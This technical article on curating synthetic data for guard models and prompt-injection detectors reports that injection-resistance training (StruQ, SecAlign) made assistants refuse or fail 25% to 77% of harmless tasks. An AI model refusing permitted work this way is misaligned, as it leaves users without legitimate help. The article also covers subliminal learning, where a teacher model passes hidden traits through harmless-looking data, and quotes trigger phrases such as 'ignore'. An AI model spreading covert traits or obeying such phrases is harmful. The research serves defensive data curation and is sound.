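Deleting injection patterns makes sense when they have nothing to do with the task. A classifier that sorts a hardware shop's messages by product doesn't need them, so deleting them from every class removes almost nothing useful and protects the judge and the generator. In data for an injection detector, the same rule removes the attacks the model should learn to catch and the quotations it should learn to allow. For a general guard model, the choice depends on whether its policy treats prompt injection as harmful. If it does, both classes need examples that contain these patterns.

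Developers who need injection patterns in the training set can keep them there and protect the other steps instead. Before generating new records, *HaloGuard 1.0* removes placeholders, low-quality text and some jailbreak prompts from the collection of existing prompts that its generator imitates. Records that its judge can't read stay in the data unjudged.

They also apply the same attack-style framings to harmful and harmless prompts, so that the framing doesn't predict the label. One harmless category consists of prompts that just happen to resemble such framings. This corresponds to the first row of the table, where the pattern appears in both classes.

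### How much trigger-word rules miss

Rai's October 2026 study tested a simple rule that scanned retrieved documents for typical injection phrases using regular expressions, which are search patterns for particular wording. On 659 test records, the rule caught 68.8% of the attacks and flagged 12.9% of the harmless documents.

At those rates, most of what such a filter deletes can be harmless. If 100 of 10,000 records contain an injected instruction, the filter removes about 69 of them along with 1,277 clean records, so 95% of its deletions are mistakes and 31 injections remain. Rai's harmless documents include many manuals and other instructional texts, so the false-alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary text. But the remaining clean records would still contain fewer instructions than before.

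Rai also wrote 120 pairs of documents that share a sentence word for word, which is ordinary documentation in one and an attack in the other. For example, "Delete all previous output" is harmless in the manual for a disk utility but suspicious in a news article. A rule that examined only the shared sentence would get exactly one document right in every pair. The regular expressions, which scanned the whole document, got both right in 17.5% of pairs.

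| System | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| ProtectAI's injection classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |
| Rai's trained model | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |

Rai's own model, which has about half a billion parameters, takes the user's question as input along with the document. It also had the advantage of being trained on data from the same generator that produced the test. On an outside collection of 300 passages that mislead with false facts and contain no instructions, it caught 0.7%, down from 14.3% before training. The regular expressions caught none. Rai considers such passages outside the model's scope, but training on one form of attack seems to have made the model less likely to flag another.

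### False alarms on trigger words

*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced the term over-defence for flagging harmless sentences because they contain words common in injections. Its test set, NotInject, consists of harmless prompts with such words. The paper attributes over-defence to a shortcut from trigger words such as "ignore" to the verdict. In one example, ProtectAI's classifier gave "ignore" far more attention than the rest of the sentence and labelled a harmless input malicious.

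Many current guard models do well on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports separate false-alarm rates for prompts with one, two and three trigger words. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the prompts with one or two trigger words and 0.88% of those with three. Granite, the most affected model, flagged 1.77% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. Each group has only about 113 prompts, so Granite's increase is from 2 prompts to 12. These are general guard models. Prompt-Guard, a dedicated injection detector, had by far the highest false-alarm rate in Rai's test.

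Training assistants to resist injections can teach them the same habit. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested two such training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, each on a Llama and a Mistral model. StruQ separates instructions from data with special delimiters, and SecAlign trains the model to prefer safe replies over ones that follow the injection. Li and Zhao gave the models 61 harmless technical texts containing phrases such as "override timeout settings". The original models refused none of the texts, while the four trained versions refused between 25% and 71%.

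Li and Zhao also gave the models 97 harmless tasks that required tools, such as managing files or bank payments. The trained versions failed at the first step in 46% to 77% of tasks, compared with 2% to 3% for the originals. They had read only the system's instructions and the task by then, so a trigger word in a retrieved document couldn't have caused the failure. The SecAlign models mostly refused, while the StruQ models mostly produced malformed commands. Li and Zhao attribute all of this to shortcuts learned from surface patterns. That explanation fits the refusals on technical texts better than it fits the malformed commands, which could come from training on a different output format.

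Meta's version of SecAlign avoided nearly all of these problems. It failed at the first step in 5.2% of tasks and had a false-refusal rate of 0.2%. The refusal rate must come from a larger set of texts, since a single refusal among 61 would be 1.6%. Still, the first-step result suggests a model can learn to resist injections without losing the ability to do ordinary work.

### Refusals

Generators sometimes refuse to write harmful text. If a refusal stays in the dataset, it keeps the label the developer requested, so an apology may be labeled as gambling content. A model trained on that data can then learn to treat the wording of refusals as a cue for the label. Developers therefore usually delete refusals. In an assistant's training data, however, a refusal may be the correct reply to a harmful request, so the filter has to keep the refusals the assistant should learn and remove those the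 generator wrote in place of the requested text.

Liu and colleagues delete refusals with a list of English and Chinese keywords. Some keywords, such as "As an AI", rarely occur outside refusals. Others are much broader, including "illegal", "harmful", "Hello!" and the Chinese words for "legal", "compliant" and "platform rules". A generated loan scam may well promise that the loan is legal and compliant, and an advert for reopening banned accounts may mention platform rules, so the filter would delete both. It probably removes more genuine examples of fraud and illicit advertising than of plain insults. Liu and colleagues then draw the same number of texts from every category, so the final counts can't show these losses.

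Even a perfect refusal filter leaves gaps in the data, because generators refuse some requests more often than others. HaloGuard's developers report that 5% to 20% of the harmful records in a typical language are lost to refusals, and more in languages with little text available for training. If a language starts with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless records, 800 to 950 harmful ones remain, or 44% to 49% of the total.

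The developers say that refusals are the only cause of the remaining imbalance, but their counts show a larger imbalance. Among the harmful prompts and their harmless boundary examples, the harmful share is 32% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean and 43% in the African languages. Some of the difference may come from another filter, in which a model deletes harmful translations that soften the original intent but doesn't check harmless ones. The developers turned this filter off for several African languages, and the African group has the highest harmful share of the translated groups.

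Asking the generator again until the category is full restores the count, but the new texts may differ from the missing ones. If the generator mostly refuses the most explicit requests, repeated attempts will fill the category with milder examples. A developer can instead send the refused requests to another generator. HaloGuard's developers do something similar for translation, using a separate model for African languages that had translated sensitive content without refusing.

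Keyword lists also miss refusals in languages the list doesn't cover. HaloGuard's original detector looked for English phrases, so when a translation model refused in Swahili, the refusal went into the dataset as a harmless prompt. The replacement detector turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of 16 standard refusals in several languages. It measures cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and deletes a text if its similarity to any of the refusals exceeds 0.72.

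In the developers' tests, refusals in other languages scored between 0.85 and 0.95 and genuine content between 0.40 and 0.61, so the threshold lies near the middle of a wide gap. A message that quotes a chatbot's refusal and asks what it means could score within that gap or above it. Like the security student, the user who sends it is harmless, but a filter could easily remove the message.

### Malformed text

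Some generated text is broken. A translation model may repeat itself endlessly, leave part of a template in its answer, translate its own instructions or return "N/A". HaloGuard's developers found repeated tokens in over 27% of one provider's output in Yoruba. Their repetition filter deletes a translation of eight or more words if fewer than 40% of its words are distinct, or if any pair of neighbouring words occurs at least four times. In a pilot with five languages, the filter caught every faulty text the developers had observed and made no mistakes in Tamil, Czech or Greek.

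These limits suit HaloGuard's translations, which have a median length of 51 tokens, but they would be risky for longer records. The share of distinct words falls as a text grows, and an ordinary English text of a few hundred words can easily contain "of the" four times, so the same limits would act as a length filter. They could also delete real messages from people who repeat themselves because they are angry or distressed, which matter for training a guard model that covers harassment or self-harm.

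Repairing a record avoids this kind of selection. When part of the template remains in a HaloGuard translation, a second program extracts the translation and keeps the record. HaloGuard's developers delete only outputs with nothing to recover, and they log the records they reject or rewrite. With such a log, the developer in the running example could see which rules deleted the 1,200 harmful records and which topics those records came from.

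### What a filter can't detect in single records

All the filters so far judge one record at a time, so they can't detect a trait spread thinly over thousands of harmless-looking records. Suppose a certain number appears in 1% of records from a normal generator and 1.2% of records from a generator with a hidden preference. One record containing that number is very weak evidence of the preference, but in 10,000 records the expected count rises from 100 to 120, a difference of about two standard deviations. A model trained on all the records can pick up many such small differences at once.

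Cloud and colleagues reported an effect of this kind in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one example, a teacher model receives an instruction to love cats and then continues sequences of random numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. A student model then trains on the remaining answers without seeing the instruction. When later asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

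Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 sequences per dataset and 50 test questions, each asked 100 times. In one test, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The result was fragile, because the share was only 12.9% without the system prompt at test time, and the effect did not appear for some animals, such as dolphins.

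The effect also depended on the training method. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. The effect was strongest with matrices of intermediate size and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. However, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found the effect when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model.

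Researchers also disagree about whether the teacher and student must share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises a proposed mechanism in which the teacher's instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and the student learns a vector that points in a similar direction. The same direction may mean something else in a different network, so the two might have to share a base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights.

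*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction for any of the three animals tested. For example, Qwen students mentioned tigers in 8.4% of answers before training on an OLMo teacher's numbers and in 2.6% after.

Tang and colleagues ran thousands of smaller experiments and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often students were more likely than every control to name the teacher's animal and, for those that were, the median increase in that probability. The first four rows are for versions of Pythia-160M.

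| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

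A shared base model therefore isn't necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. The medians for different models would be even smaller if they included the unsuccessful runs. An effect of one or two points in a minority of runs is also easy to miss in an experiment with three animals, which may explain why the OLMo and Qwen test found nothing.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the number frequencies alone could transmit the preference. They counted how often the teacher began an answer with each number, then built new sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. This removed any pattern in their order, but the new data still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, compared with only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments with chat models, shuffling the numbers had largely removed the effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*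 summarises other work that traces most of the effect to a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens.

Most of these experiments concern favourite animals and number sequences, so they don't show how often a generator passes an unwanted trait to a guard model. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that social biases can also reach a model through harmless-looking synthetic text. The simplest precaution is to choose a generator with a different base model from the one being trained. Liu and colleagues did this when they trained Qwen models on text from GPT-4o, although they chose GPT-4o for other reasons.

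### One generator or several

Another precaution is to use several generators, so that no single model's habits dominate the data. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared single and multiple generators on general questions. They took 15,000 questions with human answers and replaced the answers with ones from either a single Llama model or four models of similar size. They then fine-tuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on each version and on the human answers.

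Training on data from four generators led to more varied answers than training on data from one, but far less varied answers than training on human answers. Schaffelder and Gatt measured variety by calculating the perplexity of each fine-tuned model's answers under the original 8-billion-parameter model. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text. It averaged 1.26 after training on one generator's data, 1.38 after training on data from four and 2.68 after training on human answers. The original model's own answers scored 1.30.

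The choice of fine-tuning data also affected how the models judged text. Schaffelder and Gatt had them compare news summaries and measured how strongly they preferred those by the original Llama model, with 0 meaning no preference. The original 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.258. The score fell to 0.193 after fine-tuning on synthetic text from one source, 0.159 with four sources and −0.013 with human answers. A developer who fine-tunes a judge on synthetic text may therefore pass on some of the generator's preferences, and more of them if the text comes from a single generator.

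The safety results were mixed. Schaffelder and Gatt gave the models harmful requests combined with jailbreak prompts, then had a Llama model rate the answers for harmfulness and quality. They counted the dangerous answers, those that scored at least 4 out of 5 on both. Among the four versions of the smaller model (one source, several sources, human answers and the original), the single-source version produced 36.3% of the dangerous answers, compared with an equal share of 25%.

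With a single source, the 70-billion-parameter model gave dangerous answers less often when a medium-sized generator replaced a small one, but with several sources it gave them more often as the generators grew. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models handle harmful requests in different ways and that mixing their answers sends conflicting signals.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of generators because, as Schaffelder and Gatt point out, the models in the mixture also differ in style and safety training. The single source was also always a Llama model, so the comparison is partly between answers from the student's own family and answers from outside it. When the 8-billion-parameter model learned from a single source, that source was the same model. A fairer test would include a single generator from another family, such as Qwen.

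## Duplicate removal: similarity thresholds and what they delete

The rule filters leave the developer in the running example with 10,650 records, many of them nearly alike. Duplicate removal deletes another 2,150. This step can delete a good example because the dataset already contains a similar one.

### Why generated data repeats itself

Each call to a generator starts without its earlier output in context, so the most probable answers keep coming back. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) had GPT-5-mini write exam questions in 200 separate batches of five. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50. The share was only 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging, so a developer can't assume one rate for every topic.

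*Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025) lists the most repeated prompts in a set of 10,000 that a model wrote without personas. Five prompts account for 922 of the records. Four of them, which account for 744 of those records, ask for a summary of *Pride and Prejudice*. These four differ only in how they mark the title and whether they ask the summary to focus on the main characters' relationship or on how that relationship develops.

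Repetition gets worse as batches get larger. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025), the share of unique sentences that Claude wrote in Chichewa fell as the batch grew. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), which examines roughly a million generated poems, finds that models overuse stock words such as "light", and that which words they overuse depends on the model family, its size and the prompt.

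Lingo and Chhajer try to prevent repetition by showing the generator its ten latest ideas and the themes it has overused. Their system also rejects any idea too similar to an earlier one. It produced no late repeats, but this was guaranteed because the system rejects ideas using the same similarity limit that defines a repeat. The number of distinct clusters of ideas is better evidence. It was 17 or 18 in every run with the system and ranged from 2 to 17 without it.

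The generator estimates how likely another model is to produce the same idea, and the system discards the obvious ones. This suits inventions but would be risky for safety data, because the obvious harmful request may be the one that most people send.

### Extra weight and leaked test questions

Every copy of a record gives its wording more weight in training. *TuneAhead* (2026), a method for predicting how well fine-tuning will work, treats a high share of duplicates as a warning sign because copies update the model in nearly the same direction and make memorisation more likely.

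Copies may also add little. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers repeated a safety corpus of 219 million tokens to fill a training budget of 500 million. A single pass through the corpus produced most of the effect of the full budget on two refusal benchmarks.

Duplicates shared between training and test data inflate test results. The same researchers compared their safety corpus with the prompts they planned to test on. Of 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, 196 overlapped with the training data, 185 of them exactly. Only 2 of 520 prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, overlapped. The researchers therefore reported BeaverTails results only for the prompts that didn't overlap.

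*StepGuard* (2026), which concerns guard models for AI agents, looks up the most similar training example for each test example. When only the users' instructions were compared, at least 99.7% of test examples had no training example with a similarity of 0.90 or more. Similarity was higher when the comparison included descriptions of the agents' tools. A similarity score can't show whether overlap helped the model, so the researchers retrained it without the tools that most resembled those in the tests.

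Test sets can also contain near-duplicates. According to *Intent Laundering* (2026), over 45% of AdvBench's prompts are nearly identical to others in the set at a similarity threshold of 0.95. A model that refuses one of them will probably refuse its near-copies, so one success counts several times.

### Exact copies and shared words

The following two requests show how the similarity measures differ:

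- "write a phishing email to bank customers"
- "explain a phishing email to bank customers"

The first is harmful. The second could come from a bank employee preparing a fraud warning.

Exact hashing gives each text a short code, and texts that differ at all will almost certainly get different codes. The developer keeps one record per code. CuratorKIT, an open-source library by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), first normalises the text. For ordinary instruction data, it then hashes the instruction and reply together, so it keeps both records when one prompt has two different replies. Exact hashing keeps both phishing requests, and would keep four versions of the *Pride and Prejudice* prompt, or two if the normalisation removed punctuation.

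Jaccard similarity measures how many words two texts share. If A and B are their sets of distinct words, then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard similarity, J, is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. The phishing requests share 6 of 8 distinct words, so J is 0.75. A developer can apply the same formula to sets of short overlapping sequences of words or characters, a technique the textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* calls shingling.

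### MinHash and banding

The 10,650 records form almost 57 million pairs, and doubling the dataset would roughly quadruple that number. MinHash reduces the computation needed to compare them by turning each text into a short list of numbers. A hash function puts all possible words in a random order, and a text's minhash is the first of its own words in that order. Two texts have the same minhash if the first word in their combined vocabulary occurs in both, and the probability of this equals their Jaccard similarity, J. With many hash functions, the share of minhashes that match estimates J (Schönhuth, 2023, *Finding Similar Items II*).

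Banding avoids comparing every pair. The developer divides each text's minhashes into b bands of r values, and compares two texts only if they agree on every value in at least one band. Ullman, a computer scientist at Stanford, describes this as throwing items into buckets and examining only the pairs that share one. Lecture notes by Phillips (2013) derive the chance that two texts with Jaccard similarity s become such a pair:

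1. All r values in one band agree with probability s^r.
2. At least one value in that band differs with probability 1 − s^r.
3. No band agrees completely with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
4. At least one band agrees completely with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

With r = 5 and b = 20, the method requires 100 minhashes per text. At s = 0.8, s^5 is about 0.328 and 0.672^20 is about 0.0004, so the method finds the pair with probability 0.9996. The probability falls to 0.80 at s = 0.6, 0.47 at s = 0.5 and 0.19 at s = 0.4. For the phishing pair, it is over 0.99.

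Banding only finds candidate pairs, so the developer should then calculate the similarity of each pair. A script that skips this check and treats every candidate pair as duplicates will delete one text from about a fifth of the pairs with a similarity of only 0.4.

### Word order and meaning

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Precision P is the length of this sequence divided by the length of one text, and recall R is its length divided by the length of the other. The score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R). The phishing requests share "a phishing email to bank customers", 6 of the 7 words in each, so P, R and F1 are all 0.86.

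Embedding similarity compares the meaning of two texts, usually by the cosine between their embeddings. It can match paraphrases with few words in common, such as Lingo and Chhajer's example of "smart water bottle" and "intelligent hydration vessel".

*Fine-T2I* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings to remove duplicates from a set of generated image prompts, because MinHash can delete prompts that share a template but differ in meaning. Text from role templates often has the same mix of shared wording and different meanings. The embedding filter still cut the set from 44.8 million prompts to 5.56 million at a threshold of 0.8. Embeddings may also fail to distinguish the phishing requests, which have the same topic and differ in one verb.

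### Three projects and their thresholds

*AprielGuard* (2025) describes a guard model that the software company ServiceNow trained entirely on synthetic data. The developers compare each new record with the existing ones and discard it if its embedding similarity exceeds 0.7 or its ROUGE-L score exceeds 0.9.

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a small dataset for teaching reasoning models to refuse. They collected 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates using three methods in sequence. The first matches shared runs of 5 to 8 words, using shorter runs to filter large or low-quality sources more strictly. The second is TF-IDF cosine similarity, which compares word counts after giving more weight to words that are rare in the dataset. The third is embedding similarity. After all three, 40,961 instructions (8%) remained. They also used these methods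 to remove training examples that resembled test questions.

The table applies these rules, and CuratorKIT's default for MinHash, to the phishing pair.

| Project | Measure | Threshold | Phishing pair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuratorKIT | Jaccard similarity of three-character sequences | 0.85 | 0.73 | Keeps both |
| AprielGuard | ROUGE-L | 0.9 | 0.86 | Keeps both |
| AprielGuard | Embedding similarity | 0.7 | Probably higher | Probably deletes one |
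| STAR-1 | Shared run of words | 5 to 8 words | 6 words | Deletes one if the limit is 5 or 6 |
| STAR-1 | TF-IDF cosine | 0.6 | 0.86 if all words have equal weight | Deletes one |
| STAR-1 | Embedding similarity | 0.7 | Probably higher | Probably deletes one |

The row on shared runs assumes that a single run is enough for a match.

The ROUGE-L rule keeps both requests only because they are so short. If two requests have n different words each and differ in one of them, their ROUGE-L score is (n − 1)/n and their word-level Jaccard similarity is (n − 1)/(n + 1). ROUGE-L exceeds 0.9 once the requests have 11 words, and Jaccard similarity exceeds 0.85 at 13. Duplicate removal would therefore delete one request from a longer pair with the same contrast.

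### Why the numbers can't be compared

Similarity scales differ between measures and between embedding models, so a threshold of 0.7 isn't necessarily stricter than one of 0.9. *CREDENCE* (2026), which splits texts into single claims, uses a threshold of 0.92 with the embedding model BGE-large. At 0.80, statements about when a person was born and when the same person began to reign could count as duplicates.

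*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) sets the similarity threshold from data. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 50 paraphrases of each of 30 statements, then measured the similarity of every pair of paraphrases of the same statement. They set the threshold at 0.8124, which 95% of the pairs exceeded. This value applies only to the embedding model they used, all-mpnet-base-v2. The test also doesn't measure how many pairs of texts with different meanings exceed the threshold. A developer of a guard model could measure that by running the same test on pairs of harmful and harmless requests. If their scores overlap heavily with those of paraphrases, no threshold will separate the two kinds of pair.

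Even with the same model and threshold, the share of examples removed depends on the dataset. *Intent Laundering* compares safety test sets with equally large samples of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. At a threshold of 0.8, 85% of the maths problems counted as unique. HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, reached 85% only at 0.9, and AdvBench only at 0.99. A threshold chosen for general data may therefore delete far more of a safety dataset.

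### How removal changes the mix

Duplicate removal makes common kinds of text rarer. If only one of k near-copies is kept, each record's average chance of survival is 1/k, which cancels the group's extra weight. Merging the 744 *Pride and Prejudice* prompts into one would cut their share of the dataset from 7.4% to about 0.01%. This is an improvement if the repetition was only an artifact of the generator. In real logs, however, the number of similar messages shows what people often ask, and removing duplicates erases that information.

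Duplicate removal deletes a larger share of the class with less varied wording. In the running example, it removes 1,300 of 4,800 harmful records (27%) and 850 of 5,850 harmless records (15%), before balancing evens out the totals.

The order of the records also affects which ones are deleted. Suppose record B resembles both A and C, but A and C don't resemble each other. A script that compares each new record with those already accepted will keep A and C if A comes first, but only B if B comes first. *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025) describes a method that links all matching pairs into groups and keeps one record per group. The number of records kept then doesn't depend on their order, but a long chain of similar records can put very different texts in the same group, and all but one are deleted.

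AprielGuard's rule keeps the earlier record in each matching pair. If a developer loads the harmful file before the harmless one, such a rule deletes the harmless record from every pair that matches across the two files. The harmless class then loses the examples that most resemble harmful ones.

AprielGuard adds typos, paraphrases and changes of word order after removing duplicates. This brings back near-copies, but only of the kinds the developers chose. Running the duplicate filter afterwards would have deleted many of these new variants.

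### Keeping the contrast between similar requests

A guard model learns from the phishing pair that the topic alone doesn't decide the label. If only one of the two requests remains, the topic can become a cue for that request's label, just as an injection phrase can become a cue when a filter deletes it from one class.

Developers, including HaloGuard's, often create such pairs deliberately. *RepSelect* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite examples about animal abuse to be harmless while keeping as much of the wording, sentence structure and style as possible. The more of the original the generator keeps, the more likely a similarity rule is to delete one of the two texts.

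The simplest fix is to compare records only with others in the same class, harmful or harmless. Both phishing requests then stay in the dataset. But so do mislabelled copies, such as a text that appears in both classes. A developer can list near-duplicates with opposite labels and read them instead of deleting them automatically, since each pair is either a useful contrast or a possible labelling error.

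Comparing within classes can still break up pairs. If the dataset also contains "write a phishing email to bank clients", the filter may delete one of the two harmful requests but keep its harmless counterpart. To prevent this, the developer can give both members of a pair the same identifier and always keep or delete them together. The identifier also helps keep both in the training set or both in the test set.

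*Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* uses a Gemma model to check whether pairs with a similarity above 0.90 are true duplicates, because two sorting problems can look alike but have different constraints. For safety data, the model could check whether both requests have the same intent. This takes more compute than a fixed threshold alone, and the model can make mistakes, but it only has to process the pairs that the threshold flags.

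Wang, Tu and colleagues avoided the problem by removing duplicates while the collection contained only harmful instructions. They then chose 1,000 of the remaining instructions and had GPT-4o write a harmless variant of each.

### Evidence that removal does little harm

Deleting similar records may do little harm. Ant Group's Ling team reports in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) that removing the most similar 10% to 20% of its fine-tuning data did not hurt its models' core abilities. The running example loses 20% at this step, the top of that range. When the team added repeated prompts with different replies to its preference training, in which a model learns from better and worse answers, performance fell slightly.

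The first result includes no figures and concerns general training data, where code was the most redundant. A model can learn much the same skill from either of two similar coding problems, but if duplicate removal deletes one of two similar phishing requests, the model can't learn how they differ. Tests of core abilities would probably not detect this.

*RepSelect* gives another reason to doubt that close pairs are always necessary. Ordinary safe examples from BeaverTails worked about as well as the paper's harmless rewrites for showing a model what to retain while it unlearned harmful content. But unlearning is a different task from classification, where a guard model has to tell the two members of a pair apart.

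### Deleting what single words can predict

In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) train guard models for Southeast Asian languages on generated data in which safe prompts are often questions and harmful ones are often commands. To reduce such repeated patterns, they delete the records whose labels are easiest to predict from individual words, without comparing records with each other.

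They use a bag-of-words classifier, which registers which words occur and ignores their order. Each word v has a score for its connection with label y:

score(v, y) = p(v, y) · log[p(v, y) / (p(v) · p(y))]

Here p(v, y) is how often the word and label occur together, and p(v) and p(y) are how often each occurs overall. The score is positive if the word and label occur together more often than they would by chance. The classifier adds up the scores of the words in each record. The researchers delete the 0.2% of records whose correct labels it predicts most confidently, recalculate the scores and repeat, for up to 100 rounds. They stop earlier if the classifier's confidence is close to chance and no longer falling.

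The step that the paper calls deduplication cut the data from 1 million to 870,000 records per language, which takes about 70 rounds. It can delete a unique record whose words make its class easy to predict, and keep two identical records that are hard to classify. The paper also says that the step leaves the balance of labels unchanged, but the published algorithm sets no quota for each class. If one class is easier to recognise from its words, it will lose more records.

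The method weakens shortcuts, but it may also remove easy cases that are common in real use. A blunt request for bomb-making instructions and a plain question about cooking rice are both easy to classify from their words, but a guard model must not miss the first, and flagging the second would annoy many people. Some words are real evidence of harm, so a model trained on data where they predict almost nothing may give them too little weight. The risk is limited because 87% of the records remain and the base model probably already understands the most obvious cases.

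The finished models have many false alarms. On general prompts in eight languages, the largest SEA-Guard model flagged an average of 29% of safe prompts, compared with 12% for Llama Guard 3 8B, although the SEA-Guard model had a higher F1 score (86.3 against 78.6). The removal step may not be the cause, because one version of PolyGuard, a guard model from another project, flagged 34%. A developer who uses this method can set aside a few hundred of the deleted records and check whether the trained model classifies them correctly.

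## Surface features that come to stand for the label

The word patterns that SEA-Guard's developers tried to weaken are shortcuts, which are surface features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with harm. A shortcut can be a word, a greeting, a sentence form, a language or one generator's style. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a model that finds a predictive feature may base its decisions entirely on it, even if the feature is only an artifact of the dataset.

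### How separate sources create a shortcut

Shortcuts arise easily when harmful and harmless records come from different templates, models or languages. Suppose that source A writes all the harmful records and source B writes the same number of harmless ones. For any trace s that a source leaves in its text,

odds that a record with s is harmful = P(s | A) / P(s | B)

If 2% of A's harmful texts and 60% of B's harmless ones open with a greeting, a record with a greeting is 30 times as likely to be harmless as harmful, whatever the request is. Several weak traces together can also strongly predict the label. If ten independent traces are each 1.5 times as common in A's texts as in B's, the odds that a record with all ten is harmful are about 58 to 1.

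In the extreme case, a feature that is unrelated to harm in real traffic predicts every label in the dataset. Suppose 1% of messages to the hardware shop's chatbot are harmful, and 30% of both harmful and harmless messages open with a greeting. The developer generates the harmless records with a model that always writes a greeting and the harmful ones with a model that never does. The table compares 10,000 real messages with the 7,000 training records.

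| | Traffic: harmful | Traffic: harmless | Training: harmful | Training: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 30 | 2,970 | 0 | 3,500 |
| No greeting | 70 | 6,930 | 3,500 | 0 |

A guard model that relied only on the greeting would correctly classify every training record and every test record from the same two sources. In real traffic, it would flag 70% of harmful messages and 70% of harmless ones, so its precision would be 1%, the same as flagging messages at random.

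Using such a feature lowers the training loss. The loss for a record is −ln p, where p is the model's probability for the correct label. In a simple logistic classifier, the size of the gradient with respect to the score is proportional to 1 − p. If the greeting raises p from 0.5, an even guess, to 0.99, the gradient shrinks to a fiftieth of its earlier size, and the model learns very little from the record about the request in the message.

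*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) offers a similar explanation for reasoning models that learn to refuse. Formatting and sensitive words such as "exploit" are easier to learn than intent, so the model learns them first. The loss then collapses before the model has learned to recognise harmful intent.

A feature can predict the labels in a dataset without a guard model using it. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) separate three findings: a cue predicts the labels, a guard's decisions vary with the cue, and changing only the cue changes the decisions. Decisions can vary with a cue just because it tends to appear alongside real evidence of harm. Changing only the cue gives better evidence that the guard uses it, provided that the edit doesn't change whether the text is harmful.

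### Refusals that always carry a harmless label

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited WildGuardMix and GR-Train, two datasets that developers use to train guard models. They counted how often replies to harmful prompts were refusals and how often those replies had a harmful label.

| Reply to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
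| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Other reply, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Other reply, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix have a harmless label, and only 114 of the 19,750 refusals in GR-Train (0.58%) have a harmful one. Labeling every refusal harmless and every other reply harmful would match 89% of these WildGuardMix labels and 93% of the GR-Train labels. The GR-Train counts cover only records whose written reasoning agreed with the final label, so this filter may have removed some exceptions.

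A common way of making reply data would produce this pattern. Developers give harmful prompts to an aligned model, which has had safety training and mostly refuses, and use its replies as the harmless examples. They get the harmful examples from an unaligned model, which complies. Because each model writes only one class, refusal becomes a sign of the harmless label. Feng and colleagues describe this practice as common but don't document that it was used for these two datasets.

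Refusal language is a useful cue because most refusals are harmless. But it can mislead a guard model when a reply also contains harmful content. The model should label these mixed replies harmful, but WildGuardMix contains none and GR-Train contains very few.

Feng and colleagues tested nine guard models on mixed replies. The three trained on WildGuardMix or GR-Train misjudged these replies as harmless more often than two guards trained on data from Aegis 2.0. Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 generated safe replies that respond to harmful prompts in varied ways, such as explaining the danger, offering other help or changing the subject.

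This comparison is observational. The guards also differ in base model, size and training method, and nobody trained the same model with and without the 5,200 replies. Some guards with undisclosed training data made the same mistake.

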